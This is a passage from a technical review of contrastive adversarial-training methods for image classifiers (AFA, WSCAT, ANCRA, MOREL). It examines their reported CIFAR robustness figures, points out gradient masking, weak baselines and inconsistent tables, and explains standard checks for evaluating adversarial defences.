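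Some of these measurements also contradict each other. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report that AFA's network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on its features agree on 95.34% of clean images. The two classifiers' accuracies can therefore differ by at most 4.66 points, but the listed figures, 91.01% and 82.95%, differ by 8.06. The gap on CIFAR-100 is also slightly larger than the agreement rate allows. The simplest explanation is that the numbers come from different training runs.

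### Adding AFA to a stronger recipe

AFA did much better than TRADES on ResNet-18. Park and colleagues then tested whether AFA could improve one of the best training methods at the time, published by Wang and colleagues in 2023. That method uses TRADES but adds images generated by a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set. All three runs used a WideResNet-28-10 and one million generated images.

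| Method | Batch size | Passes | Clean, % | PGD, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 512 | 400 | 90.91 | 64.18 | 63.07 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,024 | 800 | 91.18 | 65.12 | 62.39 |
| Joint AFA | 512 | 400 | 91.79 | 64.31 | 62.94 |

With the same batch size and number of passes, adding AFA lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.13 points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images, so the gain in robustness disappeared. Clean accuracy rose by 0.88 points, so AFA might still slightly improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Park and colleagues point out that joint AFA beat the longer baseline run on both measures, but that run was an easier baseline to beat because it was less robust under AutoAttack than the shorter one.

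Even the small clean gain may not come from the contrastive loss. The joint run used a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.2, a smaller weight decay and a different form of momentum, and any of these could change clean accuracy by a fraction of a point. A fair test would run the baseline with those settings and vary the weight of the TRADES penalty, which sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

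There are several possible reasons why AFA's 12-point lead over TRADES disappeared. The small-network TRADES baseline may have been weak, or a million extra images may already provide whatever AFA adds. The contrastive loss may also have had too little weight in the joint objective. Or AFA's attack may become redundant once the classes are tight, because it then resembles an ordinary attack on a classifier, which TRADES already includes. Park and colleagues did not train AFA without TRADES on the generated images, so we can't tell from their results which of these explanations are right. But AFA's large gains do depend on the setting, and the paper's claim of state-of-the-art robustness rests on a run that was marginally less robust than its baseline.

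### Two warning signs

Park and colleagues tested their ResNet-18 networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps at a fixed perturbation budget. Accuracy fell slightly for the other methods but rose for AFA, which they present as a strength. But extra steps shouldn't make a network safer, since an attacker who keeps the best point found so far can't do worse by continuing. Plain PGD keeps only the last point, so a tiny rise could be noise. A consistent rise suggests that the steps are too large or that the gradient doesn't reliably lead to stronger attacks on this network. In either case, PGD-20 overstates the network's robustness.

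The other sign is in their adaptive attack, an attack designed against a specific defence by someone who knows how it works. They used 20 steps of PGD to maximise the AFA loss instead of the classifier's cross-entropy. This attack succeeded on 28.99% of images, while ordinary PGD succeeded on 42.23%, and they conclude that AFA withstands adaptive attackers. But an adaptive attack is informative only if it is at least as strong as the standard one, and this one was much weaker. The figure for ordinary PGD is 100% minus AFA's accuracy under PGD, so it includes the 9% of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. If the adaptive figure works the same way, that attack turned correct predictions into wrong ones on only about 20% of the test images.

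The attack's weakness isn't surprising, because AFA trains the encoder for 400 passes to resist it, and it targets embeddings from a projection head that plays no part in the final prediction. A year earlier, Ghofrani and colleagues had also found that their SupCon network withstood attacks on its contrastive loss far better than attacks on its classifier. A harder test would target the encoder's output and the final layer together, using many random starts, and count an image as correct only if it survived every attack.

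Both signs cast more doubt on the 57.77% under PGD than on the 52.05% under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to catch such failures. AFA also loses only 5.7 points between the two tests, whereas plain SupCon fell from 17.90% to almost zero. If AFA's robustness came entirely from misleading gradients, its accuracy would probably have dropped further under AutoAttack. However, these figures all come from Park and colleagues' own tests, and they did not rerun the ablations under AutoAttack, so the 11-point benefit of the clean contrast set was measured only under PGD, the less reliable attack.

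### Later methods that attack a supervised contrastive loss

Other groups have since used the same min-max idea. *FACTUAL* (2024) applies it to radar images, pre-training an encoder with SupCon on a training set that includes originals and perturbed versions. The closest relative of AFA is WSCAT, which Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, designed for data with few labels. It also compares an attacked anchor with clean images, and its attack solves

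$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(z').$$

The left-hand term is the attack from TRADES, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ has almost the same form as the AFA loss. The positives are the clean images that the current classifier assigns to the same class as $x$, so the contrastive term needs no labels. Training then minimizes the same sum plus cross-entropy on clean images. For unlabeled images, the cross-entropy uses pseudo-labels from a separately trained network.

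Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks disturb only some of the fragile features that a network relies on, and that the contrastive term makes an attack disturb more of them. They reason from information theory that a complete attack would leave clean and attacked embeddings sharing only robust features. The derivation is loose because they can compute only a lower bound on the shared information, and lowering that bound doesn't necessarily lower the shared information. They acknowledge this and replace the bound with the contrastive loss. They also found that their attack makes embeddings less similar to the clean ones than the TRADES attack does. This shows that it affects the features more strongly, but not that it disturbs every fragile one.

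Their ablations are more useful than the theory because they include AutoAttack and three random data splits. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10. Only 4,000 of the 50,000 training images had labels on CIFAR-10, and 10,000 on CIFAR-100. RST (robust self-training) is an earlier method that combines pseudo-labels with the TRADES attack and has no contrastive term.

| Method | Positives for the attacked image | CIFAR-10: clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
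|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | None | 73.22 | 46.10 | 42.94 | 16.56 |
| WSCAT, same type of pseudo-labels as RST | Same predicted class | 76.65 | 53.75 | 48.00 | 18.70 |
| WSCAT | Same predicted class | 80.93 | 58.52 | 52.23 | 21.82 |
| WSCAT | Same pseudo-label | 79.04 | 54.55 | 50.77 | 21.83 |
| WSCAT | Its own clean original | 80.72 | 54.58 | 51.20 | 20.77 |

The top two rows come closest to showing what the contrastive term contributes. Both methods take their pseudo-labels from ordinary training, but the one with the contrastive term is 5.1 points more accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy is also higher. Zhang and colleagues did not run their method with $\beta = 0$, so other differences between the two recipes could explain some of the improvement. Better pseudo-labels add another 4.2 points on CIFAR-10, almost as much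 as the contrastive term.

The choice of positives matters much less. On CIFAR-10, using the predicted class beats the other two choices by about four points under PGD-20 but by only 1.0 to 1.5 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, predicted classes and pseudo-labels tie, and using the attacked image's clean original is about a point worse. Park and colleagues had argued that an attack needs class labels to avoid false negatives, but WSCAT's attack can probably tolerate them better than a purely contrastive attack because it also has the TRADES term, which always pushes against the current prediction.

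## Aligning each clean-adversarial pair while clustering classes

AFA treats an attacked image's clean original the same as its hundreds of other positives. Another group of methods uses one loss term to align each clean-adversarial pair and another to separate the classes.

### Why pair agreement needs a second term

The simplest pair term averages one minus the cosine similarity over the $n$ images in a batch:

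$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')\big),$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the embeddings of an image and its adversarial version. An encoder that gives every picture the same embedding brings this loss to zero. No attack can move its output, and no classifier can use it. In terms of the three distances introduced earlier, the movement under attack $s$ is zero, but so is the separation between classes $D$.

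The problem can appear even if the encoder doesn't collapse to a constant. Suppose an attack moves embeddings by 0.6, which is a cosine similarity of 0.82. If the encoder adds a large common component to every embedding, so that all distances on the sphere shrink to a tenth, the movement falls to 0.06 and the similarity rises to 0.998. But the classes are also ten times closer together, so an attack that could change the label before still can. A high pair similarity is therefore informative only when compared with the distance between classes.

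A classification loss normally prevents this collapse. The TRADES penalty is also zero for a network that always gives the same answer, but the cross-entropy term in TRADES gives such a network a high loss. However, a classification loss protects only the layers that the classifier uses, so if the pair loss acts on the output of a projection head, the head can collapse by itself.

A linear head makes this easy to see. The features $h$ at the end of a standard ResNet are never negative. Take any vector $a$ with positive entries and any fixed vector $v$, and let the head compute

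$$z = (a\cdot h)\,v.$$

Since $a \cdot h$ is positive, every picture gets an embedding that points along $v$, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 1, even though the encoder's features can be as fragile as before. The pair loss then passes no gradient back to the encoder, and the classification loss can't correct the head because the head isn't used for classification. Only a term that acts on the same embeddings and pushes some of them apart can correct it. The SupCon loss does this because it is much higher for a constant embedding than for well-separated clusters.

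### Alignment and exclusion

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) name the two requirements separately in *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training*. Alignment means the features of a clean image and its adversarial version are close. (Park and colleagues used the word differently, to mean that the spread within classes is smaller than the gaps between them.) Exclusion means an image's features are far from those of other classes. Neither requirement covers the spread within a class.

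Zhou and colleagues began with ResNet-18 networks already adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training, TRADES or MART. The cosine similarity between the features of a clean image and its adversarial version was mostly between 0.85 and 0.99. Between images of different classes, it was mostly between 0.1 and 0.5, with some pairs above 0.6. They conclude that adversarial training leaves the features of clean and adversarial versions too far apart and the features of different classes too similar.

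On the unit sphere, those ranges put an image at a distance of 0.14 to 0.55 from its attacked version and 1.0 to 1.34 from most images of other classes. A 40-step PGD attack still cut these networks' accuracy from about 80% to between 44% and 49%, so many predicted labels can change even when clean-adversarial similarities are around 0.9. Distances between randomly paired images are a poor guide to robustness because an attack only has to reach the nearest decision boundary, and the histograms don't show how close that is.

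### Pushing classes apart through their probabilities

For exclusion, Zhou and colleagues add a term that they call asymmetric negative contrast. It has negatives but no positives. They worry that an ordinary repulsive loss can push a clean image out of its own class region and into a wrong one, which they call class confusion. Their remedy is to control which of the two images moves, and to repel them only when the network gives both the same label:

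$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ANC}} = \mathbb{1}[k = k^o]\left(\alpha\sqrt{\hat p_k\, p_k^o} + (1-\alpha)\sqrt{p_k\,\hat p_k^o}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the predicted class of the clean image and $k^o$ is that of the negative. The network gives class $k$ a probability of $p_k$ for the clean image and $p_k^o$ for the negative. A hat marks a value that training treats as a constant. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with $\alpha$ and set $\alpha$ to 1. The right-hand term then disappears, so the loss does not move the clean image and only lowers the probability of class $k$ for the negative.

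The negatives are adversarial images. For a clean cat, the method takes an image from another class, such as a truck, and runs a ten-step targeted PGD attack to make the network label it a cat. When the attack works and the network recognises the clean cat, minimising the loss makes the network less sure that the attacked truck is a cat. This is close to ordinary adversarial training with a targeted attack. The loss never measures a distance between features, so any exclusion in the feature space is a by-product.

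It also has an odd weakness. Zhou and colleagues want hard negatives that the network confuses with high confidence, but the square root and the softmax together make the push on the negative's score for class $k$ equal to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\hat p_k\, p_k^o}\,\big(1-p_k^o\big).$$

With $\hat p_k = 0.9$, this is 0.18 when the negative's probability is one third, 0.15 at 0.6 and 0.005 at 0.99. The contrast term therefore gives almost no correction to the most confident mistakes, which should matter most, whereas cross-entropy on the same attacked truck would give its largest correction at 0.99.

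Zhou and colleagues compared their targeted negatives with three ways of choosing clean negatives, two of them based on Bui and colleagues' selection rules. They say those two rules fail at least 60% of the time with 128 images per batch, presumably because the two predicted labels don't match and the loss is then zero. The choice of negatives hardly mattered. At the best checkpoint, targeted negatives gave 63.08% accuracy under PGD and randomly chosen ones 62.64%. Random selection also took the least training time, at 6.9 hours against 9.3.

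### Weighting features by the predicted class

For alignment, they don't use a pair loss at all. Reverse attention multiplies each entry of the feature vector by the final layer's weight for one class:

$$h_j^{\text{new}} = h_j\,\omega_{jc}, \qquad c = \begin{cases} y & \text{in training,}\\ \text{the predicted class} & \text{in testing.}\end{cases}$$

The linear layer then computes the final scores from the weighted features. Zhou and colleagues apply the weighting after each of the two modules before the classifier and add a classification loss on the scores that choose the class. They argue that a clean image and its adversarial version get the same weights and so become more similar, while images of different classes get different weights and become less similar.

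Weighting the features by the predicted class's weights can also widen that class's lead. Suppose a toy network has two features, with weights $(1,-1)$ for cats and $(-1,1)$ for dogs, and a picture has features $(1.0,\,0.8)$. The cat score is 0.2 and the dog score is −0.2, so the network narrowly predicts a cat. Weighting the features by the cat weights gives $(1.0,\,-0.8)$, and the final scores become 1.8 and −1.8. The network still predicts a cat, but the lead grows from 0.4 to 3.6.

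The weighting changes the attacker's gradient but not the decision boundary. If an attacker changes the features to $(0.8,\,1.0)$, the network still predicts a dog. As long as the predicted class is a cat, the final cat score is $h_1 + h_2$ and the dog score is its negative, so a gradient attack tries to lower both features together. This doesn't change $h_1 - h_2$, which determines the label. An attack without gradients does no better, because the final lead stays at 3.6 from $(1.0,\,0.8)$ to the boundary, so the attacker can't use it to tell whether they are getting closer.

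The same example casts doubt on the measured alignment and exclusion. The feature vectors $(1.0,\,0.8)$ and $(0.8,\,1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98 before weighting and −0.98 after each is weighted by its own predicted class, so two nearly identical vectors look clearly excluded. With the same weights for both, the similarity stays at 0.98, so sharing weights doesn't necessarily bring a pair closer.

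After training with both components, Zhou and colleagues found similarities between 0.95 and 0.99 for clean-adversarial pairs and between −0.05 and 0.1 for images of different classes. Unweighted ResNet-18 features can't have a negative similarity, so the histograms probably show similarities between weighted features. If so, these similarities mostly depend on whether the network gave two images the same label.

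### How much robustness the two components add

The full method, ANCRA, can be added to any adversarial training loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The adaptive PGD attack maximises the total training loss, including the part computed from the intermediate scores.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | Adaptive PGD | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack | Adaptive PGD |
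|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 80.90 | 44.35 | 42.14 | – | 17.76 | – |
| + ANCRA | 85.10 | 89.03 | 59.15 | 54.43 | 34.44 | 26.07 |
| TRADES | 78.92 | 48.40 | 45.44 | – | 21.35 | – |
| + ANCRA | 81.70 | 82.96 | 59.70 | 61.68 | 35.81 | 31.68 |
| MART | 79.03 | 48.90 | 43.88 | – | 21.04 | – |
| + ANCRA | 84.88 | 88.56 | 59.62 | 56.96 | 35.05 | 28.54 |

All three ANCRA networks classify CIFAR-10 images more accurately under PGD-40 than without an attack. The attack therefore isn't working, and the PGD-40 figures don't measure robustness.

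The AutoAttack figures are too high as well. For PGD training with ANCRA, accuracy under AutoAttack is 59.15%, but a single PGD attack that takes the intermediate scores into account lowers it to 54.43%. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive attack lowers accuracy by four to eight points more than AutoAttack does for all three networks. AutoAttack works on the final scores, which reverse attention changes. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless use the AutoAttack figures to claim a lead over the ResNet-18 entries on RobustBench.

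Three other experiments in the paper support the same conclusion. In one, adversarial images generated against a separate TRADES network reduced the accuracy of the TRADES version of ANCRA to 60.66%. That attack didn't use the ANCRA network's weights. PGD-40 had full access to them, so it should have done at least as much damage, but it left accuracy at 82.96%.

Zhou and colleagues also added reverse attention to finished networks without further training. Accuracy under PGD-40 rose by 31.18 points for PGD training, 31.26 for TRADES and 18.08 for MART. They present this as a defence for deployed systems that takes little compute. But the encoder's parameters were unchanged, and the final predictions mostly repeat the intermediate ones. An attacker could leave out the extra layer while searching for a perturbation, and that perturbation would probably still fool the full network.

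The remaining evidence is the comparison with single-step attacks in the ablation of the TRADES version. The figures for reverse attention come from the adaptive attacks.

| Training | Clean | One gradient step | PGD-40 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 78.92 | 59.60 | 48.40 | 47.59 |
| + negative contrast | 80.77 | 63.44 | 54.18 | 49.84 |
| + reverse attention | 80.46 | 61.48 | 61.59 | 72.15 |
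| + both | 81.70 | 61.56 | 61.68 | 72.36 |

With reverse attention, forty steps of PGD do no more damage than one step, and the forty-step Carlini–Wagner attack does much less. Even the adaptive attacks evidently miss most adversarial examples.

The result for negative contrast alone is more believable, because nothing in that network interferes with the attack. Accuracy rises by 5.8 points under PGD but only 2.3 under Carlini–Wagner. Part of the gain may also come from a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues trained their main networks with a learning rate of 0.01. When they ran TRADES with 0.1, its best checkpoint reached 82.46% on clean images and 52.17% under PGD. Compared with that run, negative contrast is two points better under PGD and 1.7 points worse on clean images. The paper did not report AutoAttack results for negative contrast alone.

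The most reliable test of the complete method used larger networks and a version of AutoAttack adapted to the method. Adding ANCRA to TRADES raised accuracy under this attack from 51.11% to 51.85% for a WideResNet-28-10 and from 50.79% to 51.99% for a WideResNet-34-10. A gain of about one point is plausible, but the same difficulty with reverse attention affects these attacks, so they may still overstate the gain. The network also depends on the weighting. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from a trained ResNet-18, clean accuracy dropped from 81.81% to 59.77%.

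### MOREL: extra modules during training only

Hotegni and Peitz (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning*, propose MOREL, which avoids this kind of problem by discarding its added modules after training, so an attacker faces an ordinary classifier. MOREL also includes both terms needed according to the constant-encoder argument: a direct loss on each clean-adversarial pair and a SupCon-style loss on classes.

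Each training step first perturbs the batch with PGD, then passes the clean and perturbed versions of every image through the encoder to get features $h_i$ and $h_i'$. A linear projection then maps both to a smaller space, $u_i = W h_i$.

Next, an attention module mixes the projected features of images that share a label. Attention replaces each vector by a weighted average of transformed vectors, with larger weights for those it matches better. In its basic form, restricted to one class, it computes

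$$z_i = \sum_{j:\,y_j = y_i} a_{ij}\, V u_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((Q u_i)\cdot(K u_j)/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{l:\,y_l = y_i}\exp\big((Q u_i)\cdot(K u_l)/\sqrt{d}\big)},$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the vectors $Q u_i$. Each cat's embedding becomes a blend of the cats in the batch. The module needs the true labels to know which features to mix, which is one reason why it can't stay in the network at test time.

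Two losses act on the result. The cosine loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ from above and pulls each $z_i'$ towards its own $z_i$. The multi-positive contrastive loss has the form of SupCon:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \sum_{i=1}^{2n}\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}.$$

The sum to $2n$ implies that clean and adversarial embeddings both enter, whereas the accompanying text restricts the loss to clean ones. The difference turns out to matter. Together the two losses form the representation objective,

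$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + 0.00001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}.$$

The other objective, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{acc}}$, trains the classifier. It can be TRADES, MART or LOAT (logit-oriented adversarial training), a more recent method that regularises the logits, the scores a network converts into probabilities.

### Combining the two objectives

Hotegni and Peitz treat the two objectives as a multi-objective optimisation problem, where improving one may worsen the other. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without worsening the other. The usual way to find such solutions is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, but when the set of attainable loss values isn't convex, some Pareto optimal solutions don't minimise any weighted sum.

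Conic scalarization gets around this by adding absolute values. With a reference value $b_j$ for each objective, it minimises

$$\sum_{j} k_j\,(\mathcal{L}_j - b_j) + \gamma\sum_{j}|\mathcal{L}_j - b_j|, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < \min_j k_j.$$

The absolute values bend the straight contour lines of a weighted sum at the reference point. The resulting cone-shaped contours can reach solutions in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, but only if the reference point is well placed. If no loss falls below its reference value, as when the reference is zero and the losses can't be negative, each absolute value equals the difference itself. The expression is then a weighted sum with weights $k_j + \gamma$, which can't reach those solutions.

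The representation objective has a weight of 0.1. Since $\gamma$ must be smaller than that, it can at most double the weight.

### A gain smaller than the spread between baselines

When MOREL was used with TRADES on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a ResNet-18's best checkpoint rose from 79.00% to 79.96% on clean images and from 49.94% to 50.64% under PGD-20. The improvement in robustness, which Hotegni and Peitz call significant, amounts to 70 of the 10,000 test images. Because both figures rose, MOREL isn't just trading robustness for clean accuracy, as one could by changing the weight of the TRADES penalty.

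Other groups' TRADES runs are better than this. Park and colleagues measured 80.84% on clean images and 51.23% under PGD-20 with a ResNet-18, and Li and colleagues listed 51.41% under PGD-20. The attack budgets are practically the same. Zhou and colleagues' TRADES run with the higher learning rate did even better, under a 40-step attack. Ordinary differences in training recipe therefore change TRADES's results by more than MOREL does, and a gain over the weakest of these baselines may not carry over to the strongest.

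### What the contrastive term contributes

The contrastive loss has a weight of 0.00001 inside an objective that itself has a weight of 0.1, so its weight in the total is one millionth, or just under two millionths with the largest possible $\gamma$. Its gradient is too small to offset the small weight. The gradient with respect to the anchor's embedding is $1/\tau$ times the difference between two averages of unit vectors, so its length is at most $2/\tau$. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, that limit is 20, or 0.0002 after multiplying by the inner weight. The cosine loss for a single pair with a nearly perfect similarity of 0.997 still has a gradient of 0.077, almost 400 times as large. Whether one sums or averages over the small batch changes the ratio, but not enough to make the two gradients comparable.

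Hotegni and Peitz used only eight images per batch, which weakens the term further. If only clean embeddings enter the loss, an anchor on CIFAR-10 has on average $7/10 = 0.7$ other images of its class as positives, and on CIFAR-100 it has 0.07. The chance of having none is $0.9^7$, or 48%, on CIFAR-10 and 93% on CIFAR-100. Nothing pulls an anchor without positives towards its class, and the loss is undefined for it because the formula divides by the number of positives.

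If adversarial embeddings enter too, as the formula suggests, every anchor has at least one positive, its own counterpart. The averages become

$$1 + \frac{2\times 7}{10} = 2.4 \quad\text{on CIFAR-10}, \qquad 1 + \frac{2\times 7}{100} = 1.14 \quad\text{on CIFAR-100}.$$

The loss is then always defined, but on CIFAR-100 most of its pull duplicates that of the cosine loss. It still pushes images of different classes apart, which the cosine loss can't do. In either case, it doesn't cluster classes the way SupCon does with a hundred positives per anchor.

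The small batches also limit what the attention module can do. On CIFAR-100, more than nine in ten images have no other image of their class in the batch, so the module can mix them with, at most, their own adversarial versions.

Larger batches would provide more positives but would not help with the weight. The usage example for the released package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, uses batches of 128 images. With clean embeddings only, each anchor then has an average of 12.7 positives for CIFAR-10 and 1.27 for CIFAR-100, and 28% of CIFAR-100 anchors still have none. Anyone who follows the example therefore trains with a contrastive loss quite different from the one used for the paper's results.

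The ablation is consistent with this arithmetic. Removing both the contrastive loss and the attention module lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 50.18% to 50.03%, a difference of 15 test images. The complete method scored 50.18% in the ablation but 50.64% in the main comparison, a gap three times as large, perhaps because of a different run or checkpoint. Because both components were removed together, even the 0.15-point drop can't be attributed to the contrastive loss. The attention module changes what the cosine loss acts on and could easily account for the drop.

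In practice, MOREL is TRADES with a cosine loss on projected features. That might still be worthwhile, but it can't support the idea that clustering classes with a contrastive loss makes a network robust. Testing that idea would require training with batches of a few hundred images and a contrastive weight several orders of magnitude larger, then comparing the result with a TRADES baseline trained at the same batch size.

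### Near-perfect pairs in loose clusters

Hotegni and Peitz also measured the embeddings. The similarity of clean-adversarial pairs exceeds 0.997, so the cosine loss aligned them as intended. The average distance within a class is about 0.9 times the average distance between classes. This ratio would be 0 if each class collapsed to a single point and 1 if class made no difference to distance.

To see how loose these clusters are, let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared distance of embeddings from their class centre and assume it is equal for all classes. Two images from one class then have a mean squared distance of $2\sigma^2$, and two images from different classes have $2\sigma^2 + D^2$. If the ratio of 0.9 refers to cosine distances, which are proportional to squared distances on the sphere,

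$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2 + D^2} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \approx 0.47\,\sigma.$$

If it refers to ordinary distances, $D$ is roughly $0.68\,\sigma$, so the class centres are closer to each other than a typical image is to its own centre. The condition that guarantees a correct nearest-centre prediction, $r + s < D/2$, then fails for typical images even if attacks don't move the embeddings. In that case the losses have not produced tight clusters, though a classifier can still do well if most of the spread lies in directions that don't separate the classes.

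Hotegni and Peitz don't report the same ratio for TRADES alone, which would make theirs easier to interpret. Bui and colleagues found a ratio of 0.64 for plain adversarial training and 0.48 for their own contrastive method. They used cosine distances in a smaller network's features, so the comparison is rough, but 0.9 isn't impressive beside those figures. The 0.9 was also measured in a space where the attention module has already used the labels to blend images of the same class. That should make classes look tighter than they are in the encoder's output, which is all the finished classifier uses.

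A nearly collapsed projection would produce the same two measurements. It would bring every pair close together and shrink the distances within and between classes alike, so the ratio would stay near 1. The average similarity between images of different classes would show whether this has happened. If it is also around 0.99, a pair similarity of 0.997 doesn't show that clean-adversarial pairs in particular are aligned. Measuring pair similarity and class separation on the encoder's features, before the projection, would be an even better test.

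### Two AutoAttack figures for one network

MOREL's results with MART contain an error that makes its robustness figures less trustworthy. For the network at the end of training, one table lists an accuracy of 69.91% under AutoAttack and another lists 45.27%, which is also the accuracy under Square Attack.

Square Attack is one of AutoAttack's members, so the 69.91% can't be right unless the two tests used different settings.

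The lower figure is possible but probably wrong too. For AutoAttack and Square Attack to agree to the second decimal, the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack would have to fail on every image that Square Attack did not break. On adversarially trained networks, the gradient-based attacks usually break more images than Square Attack. More likely, the Square Attack result ended up in the AutoAttack column, in which case the network's true accuracy under AutoAttack is below 45.27%.

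## Whether the reported gains survive strong evaluation

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may lower it. A gain from a contrastive loss is believable only if the attack was strong against both the contrastively trained network and the baseline, and the baseline was well trained.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are useless to an attacker, but the network is as easy to fool as before. Suppose a designer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before it enters the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But every value lies within 0.025 of a point where the rounding switches. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can therefore push any pixel across such a point and change its rounded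 value by 0.05, more than the budget. The attacker only has to compute the gradient without the rounding step to find out which pixels to push.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described how a defence can seem robust because it obscures the gradients that attacks rely on. Carlini and colleagues then published a guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude three kinds of network from their public leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020): networks whose gradient with respect to the input is zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. They argue that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

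These three rules don't catch everything. Zhou and colleagues' reverse attention breaks none of them, yet it left PGD-40 almost harmless. AutoAttack can also raise a warning when it may have overestimated a network's robustness. In those cases, the maintainers particularly want attacks designed for the specific defence, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. A later copy there repeats the offer to add any adaptive evaluation that complements the standard test.

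### What the standard checks show

More attack steps should not raise a network's measured accuracy. Bui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with plain SupCon on clean CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy fell from 1.2% under five steps of PGD to 0% under 250 steps. This makes it look even more likely that the attack failed when Park and colleagues measured 17.90% for SupCon under PGD-20. Their own method, AFA, fails this check because its accuracy rose with the number of steps.

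A large enough budget should bring accuracy down to zero. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then give every image the same label, which is right for only 10% of a balanced CIFAR-10 test set, and a proper attack should lower accuracy further. If accuracy stays well above 10% at that budget, the attack is broken. Park and colleagues raised the budget while keeping 20 steps, and every network lost accuracy. AFA was the most accurate at the usual budget but fell slightly below A-InfoNCE, a contrastive method without labels, at large budgets. The drop in AFA's accuracy is mildly reassuring, since it shows that PGD's gradients on the AFA network are of some use.

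Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because the white-box attacker knows more. Hotegni and Peitz tested their method, MOREL, with adversarial images made for a separate ResNet-50. With TRADES as its classification loss, MOREL lost only 1.7 points of accuracy on these images, against 29 points under white-box PGD-20. But this is a weak check, because the ResNet-50 was trained only on clean images, and its adversarial images transfer poorly to robust networks. Zhou and colleagues made adversarial images with adversarially trained networks, and those images cut the accuracy of a plain TRADES network from 78.92% to 58.96%.

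This check should compare a black-box attack with the strongest white-box attack available, and MOREL's results also show why. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did more damage than 100 steps of PGD to every ResNet-18 in the paper, including the baselines. Plain TRADES kept 46.45% accuracy under Square Attack and 49.08% under PGD. That difference alone would suggest gradient masking, but the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the same network's accuracy to 39.41%. The gradients are evidently useful, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss uses them poorly here.

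The Carlini–Wagner attack also gives the best estimate of MOREL's robustness, since the paper's AutoAttack figures contradict each other. With MART as the classification loss, the final network kept 40.58% accuracy under it, so even the lower AutoAttack figure, 45.27%, overstates the network's robustness. At the best checkpoints, MOREL was slightly more accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack than TRADES, MART and LOAT in every comparison. The gains were 0.24, 0.35 and 0.81 points respectively on CIFAR-10, and 0.04, 1.58 and 1.26 points on CIFAR-100.

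An adaptive attack should be at least as strong as the default one, but AFA's adaptive attack was much weaker than ordinary PGD. Running an adaptive attack also isn't enough to show that a defence is robust, since Tramèr and colleagues found that new adaptive attacks broke many defences whose designers had already tried their own.

### Baselines from other groups

Park and colleagues claim that their method beats TRADES and ordinary adversarial training by 12 to 14 points under AutoAttack. Other groups have trained the same baselines with the same type of network and nearly the same attack budget. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The groups used different numbers of PGD steps, so the last column allows only a rough comparison.

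| Training | Measured by | PGD, % | AutoAttack, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Park and colleagues | 49.18 | 38.15 | 11.0 |
| Adversarial training | Zhou and colleagues | 44.35 | 42.14 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | Fan and colleagues | 49.89 | 46.19 | 3.7 |
| Adversarial training | Bui and colleagues | 52.95 | 48.81 | 4.1 |
| TRADES | Park and colleagues | 51.23 | 40.03 | 11.2 |
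| TRADES | Li and colleagues | 51.41 | 45.41 | 6.0 |
| TRADES | Zhou and colleagues | 48.40 | 45.44 | 3.0 |
| AdvCL | Park and colleagues | 53.93 | 41.08 | 12.9 |
| AdvCL | Fan and colleagues | 52.77 | 49.77 | 3.0 |

AFA reached 52.05% under AutoAttack, but its lead shrinks when each baseline is represented by its highest independently reported figure. The lead falls from 13.9 points to 3.2 over adversarial training, from 12.0 to 6.6 over TRADES, and from 11.0 to 2.3 over AdvCL. The lead over TRADES might shrink further if someone tuned TRADES as carefully as Bui and colleagues tuned adversarial training.

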